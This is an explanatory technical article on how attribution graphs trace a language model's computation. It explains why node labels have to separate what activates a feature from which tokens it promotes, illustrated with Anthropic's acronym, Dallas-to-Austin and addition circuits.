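# Separating detection features from "say X" features when labeling attribution-graph nodes

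## Attribution graphs and the nodes that need labels

An attribution graph shows the steps a language model takes to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent parts of the model's computation, and its edges show how strongly each part contributes to later ones. Anthropic researchers introduced the current form of the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for generating attribution graphs for openly available models. By August, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals (Lindsey, Ameisen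 et al., *The Circuits Research Landscape*, 2025).

People read these graphs as a chain of steps in which the model recognized one thing, inferred a second and then produced a word. That reading depends on the nodes' labels, which someone has to add because the method doesn't supply them.

### How a transformer picks its next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at each token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it,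 so later layers can use it directly.

Attention layers move information between positions. In "Anna put down her cup because she", an attention layer can carry information about Anna forward to the word "she". The layer computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. Each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result.

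After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, the model's raw score for that token as the next one, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A component in any layer can therefore raise a token's logit without relying on later layers, by adding to the stream a vector that resembles that token's stored vector.

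### From neurons to features

Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron is active in several unrelated settings. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this in part to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, also note that neurons often have nonzero values, which makes it hard to decide when one counts as "on".

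The usual remedy is to train a transcoder, a sparse network that substitutes for an MLP layer by learning to reproduce the layer's output from its input. A transcoder has far more units than the residual stream has dimensions, often 32 times as many or more, and training limits how many are active at once. As a result, each unit, called a feature, tends to become active for one recognizable thing. Every feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads in the residual stream, which determines when it is active. It also has a decoder vector, the direction it writes, which determines what it changes downstream.

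Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, also yield sparse features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's activations, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does to its input. This difference matters for tracing because a transcoder carries the computation across the nonlinear step inside the MLP, so a researcher can calculate the effect of one feature on another without working through the neurons in between.

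An ordinary transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens graphs, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. They acknowledge that if the original model really does build up the concept over many layers, the CLT hides this.

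CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, and much of the open work uses per-layer transcoders instead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, studies the Qwen-3 models with transcoders of 163,840 features per layer. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Some researchers trace circuits without a substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons, though it acknowledges that these tend to be harder to interpret than learned features. It also finds that about a hundred neurons are enough to control the model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Neurons take the place of features in such graphs and need labels just as much.

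### Freezing the model on one prompt

Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders works only moderately well, because small errors compound from layer to layer. Anthropic's best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's top next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For tracing, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid only for a single prompt.

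The construction first replaces the MLP neurons with features. Then, at each layer and position, it measures what the transcoder missed on this prompt and adds that back as a constant, called the error term. Finally, it freezes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values from the original model's run. Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. The resulting model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on this one prompt.

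Freezing makes the effects between features linear. In a normal run, changing one feature can alter which positions a later attention layer attends to, or the number a normalization step divides by, so the feature's effect depends on the rest of the computation. When these are held fixed, only addition and multiplication by constants lie between an earlier feature and a later one, so doubling the earlier feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to the later one. The contributions from all earlier nodes add up to the later feature's input, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether the later feature becomes active.

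The tradeoff is that the graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. A 2025 follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds the missing attention computations, and Neuronpedia now offers graphs with a separate type of node for attention.

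The replacement model can match the original model's output without computing it the same way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by setting the activations of chosen features to new values in the original model and measuring what changes. By their rough estimate, the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

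### Nodes, edges, pruning and supernodes

The standard graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes represent the tokens of the prompt as they enter the model.
- Feature nodes represent one active feature at one token position, so a feature active on three words appears three times.
- Error nodes represent what the transcoder missed. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.
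- Output nodes represent the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The software of Hanna and colleagues takes as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another, and indirect effects pass through several edges in a row. Each graph describes a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

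The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The usual algorithm adds up each node's influence on the output along every path through the graph, then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. It prunes edges the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about 1 in 10 nodes and 1 in 500 edges.

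Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice greatly changes how many nodes a reader sees. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the default setting leaves 55 nodes, a 95% threshold leaves 236, and a 70% threshold leaves 27.

That acronym example is small, whereas a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model that appears in many of the later studies. These graphs had 40 to 80 features each after heavy pruning and about 585 at a looser setting. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 600 to 5,000 features in a single Gemma-2-2B graph for a short factual prompt.

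To make such a graph readable, researchers group nodes that play the same role on the prompt into a single supernode. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with another made-up name, "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so they go into one supernode. The grouping depends on the prompt and, as the researchers acknowledge, on judgment. They tried to automate it by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

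### Where the names come from

The computation gives each feature node an address and little else. In a code example from Hanna and colleagues, one address is layer 8, position 3, feature 3829. The numbers don't show whether the feature relates to basketball, plural nouns or closing brackets.

To find out what a node represents, a researcher clicks on it. The interface shows text passages in which the feature is strongly active (its activating contexts), the tokens whose logits it most raises and lowers, and the nodes it connects to. The researcher studies these and types a short label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels "very rough interpretations". Later systems automate this work but keep the same order. *ADAG* (2026), for example, traces the circuit first,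 then groups the nodes and writes descriptions for them.

Labeling nodes by hand is slow. Patel and colleagues write that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, citing Anthropic's biology paper for the figure. Lindsey and colleagues made a slightly different claim in that paper. They wrote that, to a trained eye, key mechanisms can emerge in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, with validation taking longer. These figures are experienced users' impressions rather than timed measurements, and fully labeling several hundred nodes could well take more time. Still, an hour or two per prompt is enough to explain why people take shortcuts, and the obvious one is to look at only part of what the interface displays.

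In a finished diagram, the arrows come from a calculation, while a person, or lately a language model, writes the node labels to summarize some evidence. A wrong label doesn't affect the edge weights, but it changes what the graph appears to show.

A node's label can describe what activates the node or what the node promotes. Suppose the attribution graph for the prompt "For lunch I had peanut butter and" contains a feature node on the word "and". The feature activates on passages containing "peanut butter and", so a researcher might label the node "peanut butter and". It promotes the token "jelly" and, more weakly, "jam", so another researcher might label it "say jelly". Both labels are accurate, but they suggest different accounts of the computation. The first suggests that the model has recognized a phrase and that "jelly" is produced later in the computation, while the second suggests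 that this node is already promoting "jelly".

A detection feature is best described by what it responds to in the text, and a "say X" feature, or output feature, is best described by the token or kind of token it promotes. A label based on only one kind of evidence can mislead. Someone who read only the passages would miss the push toward "jelly", and someone who read only the promoted tokens could not tell whether the node is active after "peanut butter and", after "royal", or after both.

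## Why a feature needs two descriptions

The passages that activate the "peanut butter and" feature reflect its encoder vector, and the tokens it promotes reflect its decoder vector. Only one number, the feature's activation, passes from the encoder to the decoder. Knowing one vector isn't enough to work out the other, and the formulas behind an attribution graph use both.

### What activates a feature

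Call the encoder vector e, and let x be the residual stream at one token position as it enters the feature's layer. The transcoder takes the dot product of the two, meaning that it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. The dot product, h, is large when x points strongly in the direction of e. The activation a equals h if h exceeds a threshold θ, and is zero if it doesn't:

h = e · x

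a = h if h > θ, otherwise a = 0

Ameisen and colleagues use this rule, called JumpReLU, in their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Other transcoders use ReLU, which sets the threshold at zero, or Top-k, which keeps only the k largest values.

The rule does not use the decoder vector, d. When the feature is active, the transcoder adds a × d to the output of the MLP layer.

Researchers have often treated a sparse feature as just its decoder vector. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead treat it as a pair of vectors. They argue that reading from the residual stream and writing to it are distinct operations, and that one may be interpretable when the other is not.

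### Why the encoder and decoder can name different concepts

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, so a feature that detects a direction can usually help by writing the same direction back. Liu and Deng report high alignment between the encoder and decoder vectors of the Gemma 2 autoencoders they studied. A transcoder is instead trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output. If the layer responds to one concept by adding another, a transcoder feature that imitates this has to detect the first concept and write the second. The training objective doesn't reward similarity between the feature's encoder vector e and its decoder vector d.

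Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found three features in GPT-2 small that each detect one set of numbers and promote another. They gave the model 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is any two digits and a sensible continuation is a later year. They chose the three features in one late layer whose activations varied most across the prompts. For every possible YY, they computed how strongly that number would activate each feature and how much the feature would raise or lower that number's logit. The features responded most to years in a certain range, raised the logits of the years that followed and lowered those of the years before.

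In the same experiment, the researchers restored the layer's features one at a time, and performance dropped sharply when they restored the 24th. This feature raised the logits of all the two-digit years about equally, so it didn't help the model choose a later one. Its activation varied with the year in the prompt, as the other features' did, and only its effect on the output distinguished it from them.

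Ordinary neurons have the same two-sided structure. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared what neurons in 12 models read with what they write, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An "enrichment" neuron adds more of the direction it detects, a "depletion" neuron subtracts it, and an "orthogonal output" neuron writes something unrelated to what it reads. Many neurons fall between these types, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that one might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones, so late neurons tend to reduce what they detect.

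This matters for transcoders because many of their features are copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 openly available transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features account for roughly half of all feature activations, and in most of the transcoders they make up at least 40% of the attribution-graph nodes in the last third of the model. For these features, the pairing of a particular input with a particular effect comes from the model itself. Matches are much rarer in early layers, where the pairing could depend more on how the transcoder was trained. They also found that features without a matching neuron varied more between training runs.

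### How the two vectors enter an edge

Before transcoders, researchers who wanted to link features across an MLP layer had to measure the link through the layer's own neurons, and the result held only for the prompt they used. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one input, but the measurement doesn't show whether an English surname would do the same.

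Their solution in 2024 was to split the link into two factors. For features A and B at the same token position, with A in an earlier layer:

edge from A to B = activation of A × (decoder of A · encoder of B)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product in brackets is computed from the trained weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues used such dot products to work out what one feature detected without reading any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". When they then read the text that activated the feature, it confirmed their guess. Because they had worked backward from the encoder, their result described only the feature's input side.

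Dunefsky and colleagues also covered links between different positions, which run through attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Ameisen and colleagues kept the same basic logic and extended it to CLTs. For a source node s and a target node t, their edge weight is:

edge from s to t = a(s) × d(s)ᵀ J e(t)

J is a matrix that maps a vector from the source's place in the model to the target's, with attention patterns and normalization frozen. It sums every linear route between them. One route runs straight along the residual stream, and the others pass through attention heads, which transform the vector. A CLT feature has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its edge is the sum of the contributions from all of those layers before the target. The target's preactivation, h, is the sum of all its incoming edges.

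The fixed product can be misleading on its own. Millions of features share one residual stream, and two features that are never active on the same text can still have a large product. Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature by this product and found that many of the strongest had no clear relation to games. In an attribution graph, multiplying by the activation removes these false connections, because an inactive feature contributes zero.

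An edge to the output uses the same formula, except that an output token has no encoder. Its place is taken by the token's unembedding vector, the stored vector that the model compares with the final residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* subtracts the average unembedding vector first. This makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only a token's advantage over the average matters. Leaving out the activation and the attention routes gives the direct logit effect:

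direct logit effect on a token = decoder · (token's unembedding − average unembedding)

To list the tokens a feature promotes and suppresses, the interface ranks the whole vocabulary by each token's dot product with the feature's decoder. This dot product gives the feature's effect on the token per unit of activation. Subtracting the average shifts every token's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

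### What a chain of steps requires

Suppose that a graph contains the path A → B → C, and a reader takes it to mean that A activated B, which then activated C. With all three features at one position, the two edges are:

A → B = activation of A × (decoder of A · encoder of B)

B → C = activation of B × (decoder of B · encoder of C)

B's encoder appears only in the first edge and its decoder only in the second. Substituting the first into the second gives A's effect on C by way of B, as long as B stays above its threshold:

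activation of A × (decoder of A · encoder of B) × (decoder of B · encoder of C)

A label that describes only when B is active can explain the first bracket, but not why the second is large or even positive. A label that describes only what B promotes can't explain why A should activate B. To explain the chain, B's label must cover both. Sometimes one phrase is enough, as with the per-layer Copenhagen features that pass the same concept up through the layers, but other labels need two parts.

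When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one of its features is active at the equals sign because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. This feature raises the logits of answers ending in 5 and activates later features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues report that when they labeled such features from text examples alone, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what followed in the passages. Activating contexts usually include the next few words, which can suggest an output to the reader even though the encoder never had access to them.

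The chain would be impossible if the mistaken label were right. Features for the two numbers contribute separately to the later feature's preactivation, and their contributions add. The preactivations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four digits contribute to each pair. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. So a feature that takes its input straight from the separate numbers can't detect a sum of 5 in general. The model needs an intermediate step, and labeling the "6 + 9" feature "sum ends in 5" would hide that the feature is part of it.

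### Two features with the same input and opposite effects

In an invented example, feature A has an activation of 4 and feeds two later features, B and C. A's decoder has a dot product of 0.5 with each of their encoders, so each receives 4 × 0.5 = 2. If neither has any other input and both thresholds are below 2, B and C each have an activation of 2.

B and C have different decoders, so each unit of activation in B adds 1.5 to a certain token's logit, while each unit in C subtracts 1. Both have an activation of 2, so B raises the logit by 3 and C lowers it by 2, for a net change of +1.

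If B and C have the same encoder, they are active on exactly the same text, so someone who read only their activating contexts would give them the same label. That person might also put them in one supernode, which would appear to raise the logit slightly, even though B and C each have a larger effect on it, in opposite directions. Ameisen and colleagues say they generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes with the same sign, a condition that B and C do not meet.

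Opposing contributions of this kind are common in real models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor. These units were not transcoder features, but their contributions to the logit add up in the same way.

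### Direct effect, edge and total effect

There are three ways to measure what a feature does to the output, and the invented example shows how they differ. Assume that A has no direct effect on the token's logit.

| Feature | Direct logit effect, per unit of activation | Edge to the output on this prompt | Total effect on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1.5 | +3 | +3 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −2 |

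A feature's direct logit effect depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt, while its edge to the output is specific to one prompt. The edge is calculated by multiplying the decoder by the activation, and it includes any routes through attention heads. A feature on an earlier word can affect the output only through those routes, because the model predicts the next token from the last position. For example, when Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the edges from the Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" logit pass only through attention heads. The list of promoted tokens doesn't include the effects of attention, so it describes what the feature would promote directly at its own position, immediately after the name.

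The total effect includes a feature's influence along every path. Hanna and colleagues define it as the change in the model's performance when the feature's activation is set to zero. In the example, removing A switches off both B and C, so the token's logit falls by 1 even though A has no direct effect on it. In a real model, the total effect also includes changes to attention patterns, which the frozen graph leaves out.

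When the research model completes the acronym prompt with "DAG", the features for the word "Analytics" raise the "DAG" logit mostly indirectly, by activating "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features from layer 13 onward.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well several measures predict a feature's total effect. On 20 prompts, they removed each active feature one at a time and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. The best predictor was the influence score used in pruning, followed by the direct edge to the output and then activation size. However, the influence score uses the absolute values of the edges, so it measures how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect. In the invented example, B would receive 60% of the influence on the token, C 40% and A 100%, although A's two paths largely cancel.

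### Why promoted tokens say little about early and middle features

A feature in the last layer can affect the output only by writing toward unembedding vectors. An early feature can also affect it through later layers. To do so, its decoder needs to line up with the encoders of later features, and it may not resemble any token's unembedding vector. The software will still list the tokens the feature promotes most, because some tokens always rank highest. Ameisen and colleagues caution that these lists are typically more meaningful in later layers.

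In a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. He also tested connections between components in the middle of the model. When he used output tokens to describe what the earlier component wrote, there was no correlation with what the later one read (−0.02). When he described both in terms suited to the later component's layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, which showed a connection that the output tokens had missed.

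Liu and Deng counted how many autoencoder features have a coherent list of promoted tokens. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were similar to one another in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, almost no features passed in the early layers and more than half passed in the last. When they applied the same test to the input tokens each feature's encoder responds to, they found the reverse, with many features passing in the early layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. The percentages depend on the cutoffs, but the trend for promoted tokens held across the cutoffs they tried.

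In Gemma 2, by contrast, pass rates were high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. It uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so an early feature that writes back the word it has just read will seem to promote that word.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the tokens a feature promotes most can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output. A layer-8 feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", and its five most promoted tokens are all spellings of "primary", so a reader of that list would call it a "say primary" feature. But raising its activation enough to change the text made the model mostly repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The later layers had used the feature as information about the current word and predicted what usually follows. A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" did make the model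 write about hair, as its token list suggests.

They scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models in a similar way. The input score measures how much the tokens that activate a feature overlap with the list of tokens it promotes, and the output score measures whether raising the feature's activation makes the listed tokens more likely. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between scored low on both, so for many of them a list of tokens is a poor description of either what activates them or what they promote. Both this study and Liu and Deng's used sparse autoencoders. The exact figures may differ for transcoders, but the reason for the pattern, the number of layers between a feature and the output, applies to them too.

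### What the two names mean

Every feature has an encoder and a decoder, so detection features and "say X" features aren't separate kinds of object. The label indicates which side of the feature is more informative. Arad and colleagues found that high input and output scores rarely occur together, which explains why sorting features into two groups often works in practice. However, the side that the label leaves out can still matter to the circuit.

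Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each late-layer "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so each promotes the word under narrower conditions than its label suggests. Two such features can share an output but have quite different inputs, the reverse of B and C in the invented example.

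A middle-layer feature's inputs and outputs may be better described by other features than by words. Its label then has to come from the graph nodes that activate it and the nodes it affects. *ADAG* automates this with attribution profiles, which cover a node's inputs and outputs separately.

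## Labels given by hand in Anthropic's 2025 case studies

The "say X" label comes from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers labeled features by hand, using both the contexts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they often just wrote "say X" for a feature that promotes some token or category X, because output features are so common.

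### How the researchers read a feature

Anthropic's researchers found input features and output features the easiest to label. Input features are the simplest detection features. Each is active on a specific token or a group of closely related ones, and they are common in early layers. One is active on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize", so the researchers called it "digital". Another is active on tokens ending in the digit 6, and on "six" and "June".

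Output features are common in late layers. The researchers' example is active on several different tokens, but "dag" follows in every passage, and the feature directly raises the logit of "dag" more than any other token's. The researchers labeled it "say 'dag'" because both the passages and the logit effect point to "dag".

The evidence is often less clear. One output feature promotes a variety of sports, but to see this a reader has to recognize "lac" as the first token of "lacrosse". In the passages that activate it, the next word often isn't a sport, although a sport would fit there. This can happen because the feature affects the model's prediction, which may differ from the word the writer chose.

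Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label, so the researchers combined evidence from the contexts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and the features it connects to. For example, one feature is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. Many of the tokens it promotes also have D as their second letter, but some don't. The researchers still labeled it "say _D", with an underscore for the unknown first letter, because they don't expect the token list to capture effects that run through later features. Another feature is active on the first letter of various capitalized strings that don't seem to be acronyms. The passages have little else in common, but the tokens the feature most suppresses look like pieces of acronyms, so the researchers tentatively labeled it as suppressing acronyms.

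Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about output features in general. In their view, calling a feature an output feature requires a judgment about the tokens it promotes, the contexts in which it is active and its role in the graph.

The researchers judged human labels more reliable than machine-written ones from their experience using them, but did not measure the difference. One reason may be that a person working in the graph can consider the prompt and a feature's neighbors.

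Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the results of any intervention, so they couldn't rename a node afterwards to fit an experiment. A label chosen this way can still be wrong, but a successful prediction is stronger evidence for it.

### Constrained patching

To test a circuit, the researchers changed the activations of the features in one supernode and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the model's output. Cross-layer transcoders complicate this because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 2 helps produce the output of layer 3. Adding the feature's change at both layers would then count part of its effect twice.

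Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose the layer at which the intervention will end.
3. Run the model again. Up to the chosen layer, replace each MLP output with the recorded one, plus the change due to the altered features.
4. After the chosen layer, let the MLP layers run as usual.

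Attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the first run. MLP outputs within the patched range are also fixed, so later features in that range can't respond to the change. Indirect effects can appear only after the range ends.

The researchers usually multiplied activations by a negative number instead of setting them to zero. With a factor of −1, a feature whose activation was 3 goes to −3, which changes the MLP output by −6 times the feature's decoder vector, twice the change from removing the feature. They often needed negative factors to change the model's output meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their features capture each mechanism only partly.

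### The acronym circuit

The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", with 99% probability. In the graph, three paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the last position, where it activates features for saying the word's first letter in the right place ("say D_", "say _A" and "say _G"). These features feed a "say DAG" group, partly through "say DA_", and that group raises the logit of "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone.

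Other features represent being inside an acronym and having already written the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word matters mainly because it affects attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

The "say DAG" group contains the "say 'dag'" feature, whose activating contexts would be a poor guide to its role here. The strongest include patent text about Aquadag (a conductive coating), Dutch articles about the Museum Mesdag, and some lines of Turkish. In each case the feature is active just before "dag". Someone who named it only by the text up to that point might call it "fragments of foreign words and trade names". That label would not explain the edge from this node to the "DAG" output, and it would make the edges from "say _A" and the other letter features look like noise, although those features are the node's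 largest positive inputs in the graph.

When the researchers multiplied the "Group" features by −1, the probability of "DAG" fell to 1%. The model's top answer became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". All three still contain "DA", as expected if the last letter has a separate path. Inhibiting the features for each word also reduced the activity of the features for its initial, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of "say DA_".

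Some "say" nodes had less effect than their place in the diagram suggests. Inhibiting "say _A" or "say DA_" with a factor of −1 changed the output only slightly. The researchers note that "say _A" has one feature, whereas "say D_" has six, and that much of its influence runs through "say DA_". Inhibiting "say _A" with a factor of −5 did affect the output.

Another experiment tested whether the "Analytics" features work through the "say" features. The researchers multiplied the "Analytics" features by −10 and varied the layer at which the patch ended. The patch was most effective when it ended before the layers that contain the acronym "say" features. A longer patch holds those layers' outputs fixed, so the effect can't pass through the "say" features. This is good evidence for the link between the word features and the "say" features, because it depends on where the features are in the model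 rather than on their labels.

### The Dallas circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the attribution graph, one in which the model first works out that the state is Texas and one that relies on a memorized association between the two cities.

On the longer route, features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate a group of Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin", both directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

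The researchers needed different evidence for different members of these groups:

| Supernode | Examples of its features | Evidence that decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | Four features most active on the exact word; others active on words for "capital" in several languages | Activating contexts |
| "Texas" | Features for various Texas-related subjects, none specific to one city | Activating contexts |
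| "say a capital" | A feature that promotes U.S. state capitals | Promoted tokens |
| "say a capital" | A feature with seemingly unrelated promoted tokens, often active just before the name of a country's capital | Activating contexts |
| "say Austin" | A feature active on landmarks in central Texas that promotes "Austin" above all other tokens | Promoted tokens |

Labeling the "say Austin" feature from context alone would misrepresent this circuit. Someone who saw only the passages that activate it would call it "central Texas landmarks" and probably put it in the Texas supernode. The edge from "say a capital" to this feature would then make no sense, since there is no reason for a feature that promotes naming capitals to activate one that detects landmarks. The merged group would also hide the step from the state to its capital, which the researchers were looking for.

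One feature in the "say a capital" group promotes unrelated tokens. Someone who labeled it from those tokens alone would leave it out of the circuit. Another feature in the group promotes the capitals of countries more strongly than those of U.S. states, yet it is most active on lists of U.S. states and their capitals.

Another feature in the graph is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, but it lowers the logit of "Austin". Someone who labeled it from its contexts alone would mistake it for another "say Austin" feature and get the direction of its effect wrong. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features in late layers. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence in its outputs, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

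On this prompt, the researchers inhibited each group of features by multiplying its activations by −2. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%, instead of Austin, which was at 98% before the intervention. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer completed the prompt with a capital.

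These results show that the groups matter, but a stronger test is to replace one group's content and see whether the answer changes to match. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features in place of the Texas group. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. The researchers had not intervened on the "say a capital" features, so those features must be able to work with whichever state's features are active.

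Similar swaps produced Atlanta for Georgia, Victoria for British Columbia, Beijing for China and Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire. For the last three, the researchers had to activate the new features at eight times their normal strength, compared with twice their normal strength for the U.S. states. They suggest that places other than U.S. states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

The swaps support the "Texas" label as a description of both what activates the features and what effect they have. The features are active when the prompt implies Texas, and replacing them changes which capital the model names. The paper's study of rhyming poems uses the same kind of experiment on words the model has planned but not yet written.

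### The addition circuit

Arithmetic lets researchers examine a feature's input and output sides far more thoroughly than ordinary text does. For each feature active on the equals sign in the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues drew an operand plot, a grid showing the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The plot completely describes the feature's input side on these problems, so researchers don't have to guess it from examples.

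The shapes in a plot show what the feature depends on. A horizontal or vertical line means it is sensitive to only one of the two numbers, a diagonal line means it is sensitive to their sum, and isolated points mean it responds to particular pairs. If the pattern repeats every ten, only the last digits matter, and if it is smeared, the feature responds to approximate values.

The researchers also plotted each feature's output weights, which show how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each number. One feature promotes numbers that start with 9. Another promotes small and round numbers, along with a few others such as 360.

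The plots show parallel paths in the model. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits activate "_6 + _9" (the underscores stand for any digits), which activates "sum = _5". The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

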